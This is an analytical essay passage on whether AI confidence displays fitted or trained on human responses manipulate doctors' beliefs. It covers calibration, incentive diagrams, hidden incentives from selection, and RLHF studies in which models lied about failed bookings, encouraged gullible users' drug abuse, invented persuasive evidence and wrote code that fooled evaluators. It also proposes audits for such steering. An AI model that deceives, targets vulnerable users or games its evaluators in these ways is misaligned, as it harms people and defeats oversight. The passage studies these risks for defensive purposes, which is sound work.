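The language model that Damani and colleagues trained had a very good ECE of 0.03 on the kind of question it was trained on. If the vendor in this example used that much error entirely for steering, it could get 90 diagnoses accepted. A low calibration error is therefore weaker protection when the designer can choose where the errors fall.

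But an auditor couldn't treat the pattern of errors as proof of steering. Feng and Tang point out that neural networks often show similar errors at the extremes without any correction.

### True on average for which patients?

The vendor's "70%" is accurate for the 100 scans together, but too high for one half and too low for the other. If the weaker cases all came from elderly patients, the display would overstate the program's confidence for each of them by 15 points. A stricter rule could require calibration within groups, so that among elderly patients, 70% of the diagnoses displayed at 70% would have to be right. The vendor's merger would then fail the audit. Computer scientists call calibration across many overlapping groups multicalibration.

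Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez apply the idea to groups defined by the user's own confidence, such as patients a doctor already suspects have pneumonia and patients she doubts have it.

A calibrated display can even put cases in the wrong order for her. Suppose she suspects pneumonia in half of the patients at each displayed number:

| Displayed | Patients with pneumonia, where she suspects it | Patients with pneumonia, where she doubts it | Overall |
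|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 80% | 70% | 90% | 80% |

Among the patients the doctor suspects of having pneumonia, those displayed at 60% are more likely to have it than those displayed at 80%. To decide well, she would have to trust the lower number more, and few doctors would discover that. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that if the number is right on average at each level of her own confidence, there is always a best policy in which a higher number never lowers her trust.

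A 2025 experiment tested the idea with 703 people who played an online card game with an AI's help. People tended to do better when the AI's confidence was more closely aligned with their own. Multicalibrating the AI's confidence with respect to the players' confidence improved both the alignment and the players' results.

To do this, a hospital would have to ask the doctor for her opinion before showing her the number. She might exaggerate it if she thought this would influence the display, a problem Agarwal and colleagues raise about any system that asks for people's judgements first. Their data also suggest a limit to the benefit. A statistical model fitted to combine people's answers with the AI's estimates as accurately as possible was right on 75.3% of statements, about two percentage points more than people who saw the exact estimates and decided for themselves.

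Calibration within groups stops a harmful merger only if the auditor checks the right groups. The 55% and 85% scans might be alike in every other way, including the mix of ages and the doctor's opinions. The vendor's display would then pass every test that didn't use the program's own estimates. An auditor could require calibration within groups defined by those estimates, but then the display would have to show the exact estimate for every scan. That would prevent the vendor's merger but also forbid the single threshold that helped the loan specialists.

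## Whether fitting a mapping to people's responses already counts as learning to influence them

The mapping of Vodrahalli and colleagues is hard to classify as fixed or learned, because it never changes in use but they found it by searching for numbers that would influence a simulated person. If the worry is about managing people's beliefs, perhaps the distinction should be whether a display was chosen using data on human responses.

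That would group the fitted mapping with the learned displays that train against a simulated reader. Damani and colleagues' language model is a large trained network, but it would belong with the unaltered display because its reward depends only on its answers and its own stated confidence.

### Three ways to reach the same table

The response model of Li and Steyvers, with its general trust b and its sensitivity w to the displayed number, is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose a hospital judges its display by the log score of the doctor's belief, so that the best display is the one that makes her believe the calibrated estimate. Setting her belief equal to the estimate and solving for the display gives:

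log-odds of best display = (log-odds of estimate − b) ÷ w

With the average starting values, b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, the best display for an estimate of 60% is 43%. The log-odds of 60% are 0.41. Subtracting 0.60 leaves −0.19, and dividing by 0.69 gives −0.28, the log-odds of 43%. By the same calculation, the best display for 80% is 76%, and for 95% it is 97%. The displayed number is lower than the estimate for estimates below about 87% and higher for those above it, because the average newcomer trusts the AI too much overall but reacts too little to differences between its numbers.

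A statistician could derive this table by hand. An optimiser could reach it by trying values for a stretch and a shift, and would settle on 1/w (about 1.45) and −b/w (about −0.87) respectively. A neural network that takes in the whole scan could also reach it, given enough training and a simulated reader who reacts only to the displayed number. Each estimate has exactly one best display, so any method that finds the best display finds the same function.

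Vodrahalli and colleagues allowed only shifts of zero or more, so their search couldn't have found a mapping that shows less than 50% for the recommended answer. The form a designer chooses for a mapping also limits the kinds of influence that fitting can find.

An auditor who saw only the finished tables couldn't tell which one was made by hand. So if 43% is false, it is equally false on all three screens.

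But the tables don't show what would happen if readers changed. In the standard version of Li and Steyvers's experiment, 50 rounds of feedback brought the average b down to 0.27 and raised w to about 2.8. Here is how such readers would interpret the old table, and what would suit them better:

| Estimate | Display fitted to newcomers | Newcomer's belief | Experienced reader's belief | Best display for the experienced reader |
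|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 60% | 37% | 51% |
| 80% | 76% | 80% | 97% | 60% |
| 95% | 97% | 95% | over 99.9% | 72% |

In that experiment, the AI's confidence was an unusually good guide to whether it was right, so real doctors might not change this much. Still, a table that gave newcomers accurate beliefs could badly mislead the same people later. The statistician's table and the fitted mapping would stay wrong until someone revised them, as would the network if its training had ended. If the hospital refitted the mapping every month, or kept training the network, the display would move towards the last column.

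### Does the optimiser gain by changing a belief?

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to check whether a system gains by influencing something. The method uses a causal influence diagram, which has a node for the decision, a node for the score the decision-maker maximises, and nodes for everything else that matters, with arrows from causes to effects. For the scan reader, one arrow runs from the displayed confidence to the doctor's belief, and another from her belief to her diagnosis. Whether any arrow continues to the score depends on what the developers reward.

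A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the following holds for some alternative decision, whichever of the best policies the system follows:

average score if the variable alone were as the alternative would make it ≠ actual average score

When the diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right, the best display under the log score of the doctor's belief is 43%. She then believes 60%, and the average score is −0.67. If the display stayed at 43% but she held the 89% belief that a display of 90% would have produced, the average score would fall to −0.96. The system therefore has a control incentive on her belief, because the display affects her belief and her belief affects the score.

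Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the score. A display might change the doctor's belief every time she looks at it, but if no path runs from her belief to the score, the change is only a side effect and gives the system no such incentive. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains that a control incentive should apply only to things the system can influence, because an incentive should help predict behaviour.

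To build a display that shows calibrated confidence estimates unaltered, engineers adjust the estimates to match recorded outcomes. A doctor's belief has no effect on whether an old scan showed pneumonia, so changing that belief does not improve the match.

This can fail when doctors' actions affect the outcomes that the aid later trains on. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a system that warns drivers of collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen. An aid that predicts which patients will need intensive care could have the same effect, since a doctor who believes a warning may treat the patient in time. If the developers keep retraining the aid on new patients, the display can affect its score by changing what the doctor believes, even though nobody has altered the estimate.

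A hand-set mapping has no optimiser, so the diagram has to show the designer as the decision-maker. A designer who changes 70% to 86% so that the doctor will act on it gains from the doctor's belief, while one who rounds 70.3% to save screen space does not.

With the fitted mapping, the decision in the diagram is the choice of stretch and shift. The score depends on a simulated person's final answer, so the optimiser can raise it by changing that simulated person's belief. But the fitting finishes before any real doctor sees the display, so the diagram has no arrow from a real doctor's belief to the score. Read literally, it gives the optimiser no incentive to influence real people.

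Learning a policy may or may not involve learning to influence people. Band and colleagues' model increases its reward by changing a simulated reader's forecasts, while the reward for Damani and colleagues' model doesn't depend on what a reader believes.

These diagrams don't show an incentive's strength or direction, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams can't be used to compare strengths. Suppose a display of 60% leaves the doctor believing 71%. Correcting her belief raises the average log score by only about 0.03. Rewarding the optimiser when she accepts the advice would give a diagram of almost the same shape, but the optimiser would gain by making her certain. Everitt and colleagues add that causal diagrams can't easily represent relationships that change over time, and the way a doctor reads a number is one such relationship.

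### The loophole in rewarding a simulation

A company could use this analysis to argue that its fitted mapping was never meant to influence anyone, because the optimiser was only raising a simulated score.

Everitt and colleagues recommended a similar arrangement for a system that chooses posts to show people online. If the reward is clicks, the system gains by changing people's opinions, perhaps because emotional users are easier to predict. To prevent this, they suggest rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of each user's preferences, so that changing the real user's opinions does not increase the reward. They add that the model must predict what the user would click if earlier posts had not affected her opinions.

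The fitted mapping fails that condition by design. Its human-response model exists to predict how a displayed confidence will change someone's answer.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which Everitt also co-wrote, revises the earlier analysis and shows why the condition matters. Developers usually build a user model from data on past users. If people had reacted to posts differently, the data, the model and the system's choices would all have been different. The system therefore adapts to how its posts influence people, although the original diagram has no path showing this. Kenton and colleagues think a different kind of user model was probably intended in the earlier paper, but readers can't tell which kind from the diagram alone.

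They give another example of a diagram that misses an influence. In a common reinforcement learning design, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. A diagram that treats only the critic as a decision-maker wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings, when the critic and actor together do influence them to raise the reward. The fitted mapping divides the work in a similar way. Two networks predict people's responses, and a search adjusts the display to raise the score that the networks produce. Although the search doesn't interact with doctors, it and the networks together produce a display tuned to influence their responses.

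### Would it choose differently if people responded differently?

Kenton and colleagues propose a test for agents, meaning systems that pursue goals. An agent would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse that usually finds cheese by going right will start going left if it learns that someone has moved the cheese there. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it won't change size when the pipe gets wider.

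If a thermostat's heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold. But its designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known the heater would do this. By this test, the thermostat is an agent only when taken together with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the policy stays fixed after training and only retraining would adapt it to a changed world.

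We can ask of each display whether it would show something different if people responded to it differently:

| Display | The deployed function alone | The function with the process that makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered and calibrated on old cases | No | No |
| Hand-set for reasons unrelated to readers | No | No |
| Hand-set and revised when doctors misread it | No | Yes |
| Fitted to human responses | No | Yes, at each fitting |
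| Learned from data on human responses | No, once training ends | Yes |
| Learned from the model's own right and wrong answers | No | No |

The answer for the deployed function is the same in every row, so judging that function alone doesn't separate fixed displays from learned ones. A policy that picks up information about its reader during use may be an exception. The right-hand column does divide the designs, but by whether their makers respond to readers, not by whether the display is fixed or learned.

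By this test, the fitted mapping may have learned to influence people more directly than some published learned policies. Vodrahalli and colleagues based their response model on human answers, whereas Band and colleagues based their simulated reader on Claude's forecasts. If people began to read percentages differently, refitting the mapping to new human data would change it. Band and colleagues' language model would change only if Claude's forecasts also changed or if they replaced the simulated reader.

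A hospital could run the test before using a fitted mapping. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before a system settles its policy from changes made afterwards, when it can no longer adapt. The hospital would have to make its change beforehand, by doubling the simulated doctors' sensitivity and repeating the search. Doubling w from 0.69 to 1.38 lowers the best display for an 80% estimate from 76% to 64%. Vodrahalli and colleagues ran a related check of how the mapping depends on the accuracy of the advice, but they kept the human model the same, so their check doesn't show how much the mapping depends on the people.

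The method can also distinguish an optimiser that targets a belief from one that uses the belief to get something else. Suppose the hospital's software began to make the final diagnosis itself, so that the doctor's belief no longer affected it. An optimiser scored on her belief would still adapt to how she reads numbers, but one scored on team accuracy would stop adapting, because her belief had mattered only for its effect on the diagnosis. Under a strictly proper score, targeting her belief is safer for her than targeting her decision, though it may sound more sinister.

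One objection to the test is that including the designers makes almost everything an agent. Road signs would count, because engineers would redesign them if drivers misread them. The Weather Channel avoided forecasts of 50% because of how it expected viewers to read them, so its forecasts seem to pass the test without any optimiser or even any data.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the result depends on which variables the modeller includes. One person can consider only the fitted mapping and call it a mere table, while another includes the fitting process and calls the two together a system that has learned to influence people. For questions of responsibility, including the fitting process seems better. A printed advertisement can't adapt to its reader, but if an agency tested 30 versions on focus groups, we would still say that the agency had learned how to influence readers.

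So fitting counts as learning to influence people in the sense that matters for responsibility, although the learning is very limited. A two-parameter fit can capture people's general tendency to underreact to the AI's confidence, but not a particular doctor's tendency to give in more easily at the end of a shift. The Weather Channel example also weakens the proposal to draw the line at the use of data, since a designer can manage people's beliefs with only a guess about how they will react. Data makes the result follow people's actual responses more closely.

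### When selection restores a missing incentive

Even if no part of a system gains by influencing people, choosing among several versions of it may restore the incentive to do so. Krueger and colleagues studied this with learners that change the data they later receive. They say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner wouldn't learn that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. Short-sighted training often hides incentives because it doesn't reward the learner for the later effects of its behaviour.

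One of Krueger and colleagues' tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only the current round's reward, so it was supposed to defect.

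In the other test, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. The program can therefore lower its future error by giving a worse answer now.

With ordinary training, the learners almost never used these opportunities. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many learners ran in parallel, and at regular intervals the outer loop replaced the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also made small random changes to their settings, such as how fast they learned. Each learner's own training was as short-sighted as before.

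With large populations, the learners often cooperated in the dilemma and gave the distorted prediction in the other test. Krueger and colleagues compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that larger populations and more frequent selection made both results more common. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to sacrifice present reward for future reward, and the outer loop copies that learner once it does well.

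The problem appeared even when selection happened after every round, which left no time for a long-term plan to pay off. Krueger and colleagues suspect that selection favoured cooperators because of a correlation between rounds. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is already benefiting. They tested the two explanations separately. An outer loop that adjusted the agents to maximise their total reward over recent rounds produced cooperation only when it counted more than one round. Agents using another learning method, with no outer loop, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a particular starting point. A hidden incentive can therefore return without an outer loop.

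They also built a crude simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article raised a user's interest in similar ones, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Across 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The extra change appeared only once accuracy was above 60%, and below that population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. The researchers had built the simulation so that every recommender changed its users to some extent, so the finding is only that selection made the change larger.

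### Choosing displays by testing them on users

A hospital that compares displays by testing them on doctors is also running an outer loop. Suppose it starts with an unaltered display. Each quarter it tests two versions of the current display, one with the log-odds raised by 0.5 and one with them lowered by 0.5, and keeps the version that leads doctors to accept more diagnoses. Suppose also that doctors interpret the displayed numbers as Li and Steyvers's average newcomer does, and accept a diagnosis with a probability equal to their belief that it is correct. The hospital then keeps the raised version every quarter. After five quarters, an estimate of 70% is displayed as 97%, and doctors accept 95% of these diagnoses, up from 77%.

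Every version in this example was a mapping set by hand, and nobody built a model of doctors or set out to exaggerate. The exaggeration came entirely from the hospital repeatedly choosing versions based on acceptance. If the hospital had instead measured how accurate the doctors' beliefs were, the same procedure would have pushed the display towards the compensating table.

Something similar could happen after a single round of testing. Vodrahalli and colleagues compared four displays on paintings. A team choosing among them only by the adjusted gain in accuracy would have kept the flat display, which always showed near-certainty.

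Defenders of fixed mappings can reply that people choose between mappings slowly and can reject the one that does best. Krueger and colleagues' results partly support the first point, since hidden incentives reappeared less often with small populations and long intervals. Their outer loop could compare 1,000 learners after every round, while a hospital might compare two or three displays a few times a year. But five slow rounds were still enough to raise 70% to 97%.

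The committee's power to reject a mapping is more important. An outer loop that selects on a score will keep whatever scores well, but a committee can see that the winning table lists 97% next to an estimate of 70% and reject it. A learned policy has no such table, so the committee would have to judge it from a sample of messages. Someone on the committee also has to be willing to object, which is less likely if the vendor earns more when doctors accept more diagnoses.

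Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that any benefit from sacrificing present reward goes to the next learner to arrive. In the two simple tests this nearly removed the unwanted behaviour, though small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work in the news simulation, where the copies of the environment diverged. A hospital could do something similar by choosing a display at random for each scan, so that no version gets credit for trust it built up over the previous month. Random choice wouldn't have prevented the drift to 97%, because each exaggerated number raised acceptance as soon as a doctor saw it.

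A fixed mapping doesn't guarantee slow selection or a chance to refuse, because both also depend on how an organisation updates its displays. Many companies already test versions of their software on users automatically. If the software also adopts the winning version without anyone's approval, a series of fixed mappings can drift as the learners in these experiments did, with nobody reading the tables.

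## What a learned policy can do that a fixed mapping cannot

A hospital that keeps adopting the best-scoring table can end up displaying numbers far from the estimates. But no table can adjust the number for the scan, the doctor or earlier cases, so equal estimates always get the same number. A learned policy can adjust for all of these, so perhaps the worry about belief management should start with that extra freedom.

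### Two kinds of scan with the same estimate

In an invented example, a hospital has 100 bedside scans and 100 standard scans, each with two possible diagnoses. For each scan, the program estimates a 70% chance that its recommendation is right, and it is right on 70 scans of each kind.

Doctors confidently misread the bedside scans. They disagree with the program on all of them and give its diagnosis a 20% chance of being right, whether or not it is. On the standard scans, doctors working alone are right 90 times in 100. They disagree with the program on 30 of these scans and give its diagnosis a 40% chance. The program is right on only 5 of the 30, so the doctors are usually correct to doubt it.

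Suppose a doctor averages her own probability with the displayed one, as the loan officer did, and accepts the program's diagnosis if the result is above 50%. She will accept a bedside diagnosis only if the display is above 80%, and she will keep to her own reading of a disputed standard scan only if the display is below 60%, so no single displayed number can lead her to do both.

| Display | Shown on bedside scans | Shown on standard scans | Bedside scans correct | Standard scans correct | Team accuracy |
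|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate unchanged | 70% | 70% | 30 | 70 | 50% |
| Best fixed mapping | 85% | 85% | 70 | 70 | 70% |
| Learned policy | 95% | 55% | 70 | 90 | 80% |
| Calibrated given the doctor's opinion | 70% | 93% or 17% | 30 | 90 | 60% |

The best fixed mapping gets doctors to accept the bedside diagnoses, but it also makes them give up their own good readings of the standard scans. The learned policy avoids that loss, and doctors make ten more correct decisions in every 100.

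An order-preserving mapping shows two different numbers only when the underlying estimates differ, however much it exaggerates. In this example, the program has equally good evidence on both kinds of scan, and the whole gap between 95% and 55% comes from a prediction about how doctors will react. A doctor who used the numbers to choose which diagnosis to double-check would be relying on a forecast of her own mistakes, presented as the strength of the evidence. This is the best reason for calling the extra freedom a difference in kind. The fitted mapping also depends on predictions about readers, but it applies the same correction to everyone.

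The last row of the table shows that only the improvement on the bedside scans requires a false number. If the program asks for the doctor's opinion first, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose, it can truthfully show 93% on the standard scans where she agrees with it and 17% where she disagrees. She then decides those scans as well as she did with the false 55%. On the bedside scans her opinion adds no information, so the true figure stays at 70%, and she wrongly rejects the program's advice unless the program exaggerates its confidence.

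Rewarding the policy for the accuracy of the doctor's belief wouldn't prevent this. On a bedside scan, even a display of 100% would raise her belief only to 60%, still below the true 70%, so showing 100% would earn the best log score.

### Finding the people who respond

The policy in the example distinguishes kinds of scan, and a policy that has information about its users can also distinguish kinds of people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The reward had no term for truth. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket and couldn't see that the booking tool had returned an error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

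In another setting, simulated users confided in the model as they might in a therapist, and some wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs. The researchers had most users rate the replies sensibly, but a few, whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behavior. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage them while giving the rest appropriate advice. It could do so even when the descriptions didn't say outright that these users were gullible.

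An audit of average behaviour would barely detect a policy that treats a few users differently. If a confidence display showed 95% instead of 70% to 2% of doctors, the average displayed confidence would rise by only half a percentage point. Similarly, Williams and colleagues' model scored about the same after training as before on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

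The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using a second language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them instead.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they wrote so that harmful replies would earn good ratings. Their experiment is good evidence that training can find a small group worth treating differently, but much weaker evidence about how many real people belong to such a group.

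A policy can also adapt to what a person has just done. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained recurrent neural networks, which keep a memory of earlier events, to model how people choose. They then used reinforcement learning to train an artificial opponent against these models, rewarding it only for steering people towards a behaviour the researchers had chosen. When tested on people, it succeeded in all three tasks, which involved choosing between options for rewards, holding back a response, and making a social decision. In the first task, the software fetched new reward information before every choice, so the opponent could respond to the person's whole history. A fixed mapping has no memory, so it can't build up a doctor's trust on easy scans and exploit it on hard ones.

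Other evidence suggests that tailoring a message to a real person may add little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults talked with language models that tried to change their political opinions. Using information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. The same political arguments may work on most people, whereas the vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' study wanted very different replies from everyone else.

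### Making wrong answers convincing

A language model can also choose the evidence and arguments that accompany its answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. One of their models answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. The researchers gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and gave ten students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program.

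Truth entered the rewards only through stand-ins for human judgement:

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a model of evaluators' judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a model of chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

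Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The reading model learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence more persuasively, and to argue consistently for wrong answers where it had contradicted itself before. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed tests that the evaluators improvised. Those tests had never appeared in training, so the model had learned something general about how people check code.

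James Zou, the senior author of the study behind the fitted mapping, also co-wrote *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which studied language models competing for an audience. Two small models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 characters chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. The models had instructions to be truthful, but the reward depended only on the audience's choice.

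Harmful content became more common after training in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The largest relative rise, 188.6%, was in one model's false claims on social media, which went from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The exception was the other model's false claims on social media, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. In sales, one model misrepresented products more often after training but won hardly any more customers, so at least some of the misrepresentation may have been a side effect that didn't win customers. In a test with people, the other model's sales pitches after training won 56.2% of 925 comparisons with its pitches from before training.

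Hackenburg and colleagues also trained for persuasion directly in their 2025 experiments. They used 56,283 conversations to teach a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, whether or not it was true. For chatbots with only basic conversational training, this method raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. For models that companies had already trained extensively, it raised persuasion by only 0.63 points.

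The selected replies contained more factual claims, which appear to have persuaded people. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

In later conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) instructed models to persuade but didn't train them for it. People were poor at noticing which claims were false. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up. If doctors read an aid's notes the same way, a reward based on their reactions would do little to discourage false supporting detail.

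### Would a reward for correct decisions prevent this?

Most of these systems were rewarded for winning approval, changing opinions or producing a chosen behaviour, even when they did it with a falsehood. A display rewarded for correct decisions loses reward whenever it persuades a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis, so the worst behaviour in these experiments, such as encouraging a vulnerable user's drug abuse, has no direct counterpart. The ability to find out who responds to what may carry over. Under the new reward, a policy would use that ability to correct people's mistakes, but the reward would still not favour true numbers over false ones that worked better.

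Wen and colleagues provide some evidence that the reward matters. They repeated their training with a reward for correctness and had people judge outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and people's approval of wrong outputs rose much less than in the original training. On programming, the evaluators also became better calibrated. The model had just as much freedom in what it wrote, so freedom alone didn't make it misleading. But this reward depended only on the model's answer, not on a person's decision, so it resembles the confidence training of Damani and colleagues more than a reward for team accuracy.

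Li and Yin (2024) ran a closer test in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, altering explanations instead of confidences. People used an AI's recommendation, and a display of how much each detail had contributed to it, to predict incomes or reoffending or to judge whether a text was biased or toxic. Li and Yin trained a neural network on 272 people's decisions to predict how someone would respond to a given explanation. They then searched for the explanation most likely to produce a target decision in each case.

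People made significantly better decisions on most of the tasks when the method altered explanations to help them. When it altered explanations to promote discrimination, for example by leading people to judge men's incomes as high and women's as low, their decisions became significantly less fair. People generally noticed nothing odd about the explanations.

Li and Yin required an altered explanation to support the AI's actual recommendation overall, but not to reflect how the AI had reached it. Their method needed no access to the AI, and in the discrimination test the search started from random numbers. So a policy aimed at good decisions can help people while giving them an explanation that nobody has checked against the evidence. The same response model was used both to help people and to mislead them, so a hospital that builds one to help its doctors has also built most of what someone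 would need to mislead them.

These results probably carry over to displayed confidence, though there is little direct evidence. Bansal and colleagues trained their classifier against a simple rule that stood in for people, and LACIE changed the speaker's tone as well as its stated confidence. No published study seems to have trained a display to set confidence case by case so that people decide correctly, tested it on people, and measured how far its numbers departed from calibrated estimates.

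A reward for correct decisions can also become a reward for approval without anyone noticing. The hospital needs to know the right diagnosis to score a decision. If the diagnosis comes from a later laboratory test, the reward measures correctness. But if it comes from a second doctor who saw the same display, a display that misleads both doctors receives the full reward. Wen and colleagues' programming reward had a similar weakness, because passing two easy tests is evidence that a program is correct, but a faulty program can also pass them.

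### Errors in the human-response model

Even when trained on perfect diagnoses, a policy can exploit errors in the model that simulates its doctors. The predicted benefit of a message is its real benefit plus the model's error, so choosing messages with the highest predicted benefit tends to favor those whose benefit the model overestimates.

Suppose that a set of messages would all help a real doctor equally, and that the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The more messages the search compares, the more the winner will disappoint:

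| Messages compared | Average overestimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 12 | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 9.7 points |

The average overestimate is at most σ × √(2 ln N), where σ is the standard deviation and N is the number of messages. This limit grows slowly with N, but a language model writing a 20-word message has far more than a million possible messages to choose from.

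A mapping with two parameters gives the optimiser much less opportunity to exploit errors in the simulation. The optimiser scores each pair of values on its average over all the cases, and independent errors mostly cancel in an average. Over 1,000 cases, the standard deviation of the error falls from 2 points to about 0.06. Averaging doesn't remove errors that affect every case alike, such as misjudging how people treat altered numbers. In the trials of Vodrahalli and colleagues, people gained at least about as much as the simulation had predicted, so over-optimisation doesn't seem to have been a problem.

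A learned policy can also be wrong about which cases people misjudge. In the example of the bedside and standard scans, suppose the policy correctly predicts which kind of mistake doctors will make with probability p, and otherwise shows 55% where it should show 95%, or the reverse. Team accuracy is then:

50% + 30% × p

The policy reaches 80% if its predictions are always right and 50% if they are always wrong. The fixed mapping stays at 70% because it treats both kinds of scan alike. The policy therefore has to predict correctly more than two-thirds of the time to do better than the fixed mapping. For comparison, Li and Yin's response models predicted people's decisions correctly between 65% and 79% of the time, depending on the task.

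Better simulations would reduce these errors, but they would also help a policy exploit doctors' real weaknesses. Testing the display on doctors would reveal the errors, because the expected improvement wouldn't appear. A test that measured only decisions could miss the exploitation, since the decisions might improve.

### Holding the estimate constant

An auditor can look for this kind of steering by comparing cases that have the same estimate. A check could run as follows:

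1. Obtain a calibrated estimate for each case from a model that the display's reward didn't influence. If the aid has no separate estimate, train a second model on the same cases and outcomes.
2. Group cases with nearly equal estimates, such as those between 69% and 71%.
3. For each case, predict the chance that a doctor would accept the diagnosis if she saw the plain estimate, preferably with a different response model from the one used in training.
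4. Within each group, measure how much the displayed confidence varies with that prediction.

With several groups, the auditor can fit:

log-odds of displayed confidence = f(estimate) + γ × predicted chance of acceptance

Here f is any function of the estimate, and γ measures how strongly the display depends on the expected response. For a fixed mapping, γ is zero. In the example, doctors who saw a plain 70% would reject every bedside diagnosis and accept every standard one. The policy shows 95% for bedside diagnoses and 55% for standard ones, so γ is 0.20 − 2.94, or −2.74.

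A nonzero γ doesn't prove steering, because the policy may have found evidence that the separate estimate missed, so the auditor should also compare outcomes. If diagnoses shown at 95% are right more often than those shown at 55% in the same group, the policy has some real information. If both are right 70% of the time, as in the example, the difference between the displayed numbers comes only from the expected response. The display calibrated to the doctor's opinion passes this test, since its 93% and 17% match how often those diagnoses are right.

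The check can be simpler for a policy that has information about the doctor. The auditor shows it the same scan twice and changes only the description of the doctor, perhaps from someone who usually accepts the aid's advice to someone who usually rejects it. Williams and colleagues illustrated their results in a similar way, using two conversations that differed only in the user's character traits, and their model responded differently to each. With a language model, the auditor would also need readers to translate the wording of each response into a probability without knowing which doctor it was for.

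Such a check can miss a small group. If the policy exaggerates to only 2% of doctors, a random sample of 100 doctor descriptions has a 13% chance of including none of them. The auditor can vary obvious traits such as experience or past agreement with the aid, but the policy may have learned to use another clue.

### What limits on the policy would cost

The hospital could instead prevent some of this steering by removing the doctor's name, record and earlier decisions from the policy's inputs, so that it could not treat individual doctors differently. In political persuasion, personal information added less than half a point on average, so removing it would make messages only slightly less persuasive. But the policy in the example needs no information about individual doctors to show 95% and 55%, because the scan itself indicates which mistake doctors tend to make.

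A policy whose only input is the estimate is a fixed mapping, however large its network. In the example, restricting the policy to that input lowers team accuracy from 80% to at best 70%.

A rule that higher estimates must get higher numbers needs careful wording, because its effect depends on whether it applies within each kind of scan or across all scans. If it applies only within each kind, the policy can still show 95% for a bedside scan with an estimate of 70% and 55% for a standard scan with the same estimate. If it applies across all scans, a standard scan estimated at 71% can't be shown a lower number than a bedside scan estimated at 70%. When estimates are closely spaced over the whole scale, this leaves almost no room to treat the two kinds differently, so the policy performs about as well as a fixed mapping.

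Limiting how far the display may depart from the estimate can be much cheaper. The doctor accepts any bedside diagnosis shown above 80% and trusts herself on any disputed standard scan shown below 60%. Displays of 81% and 59% therefore lead to the same decisions as 95% and 55%. A reward for team accuracy alone gives the policy no reason to prefer the smaller distortion, but the developers could add one:

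reward = 1 if the decision is correct, otherwise 0, minus λ × (displayed confidence − estimate)²

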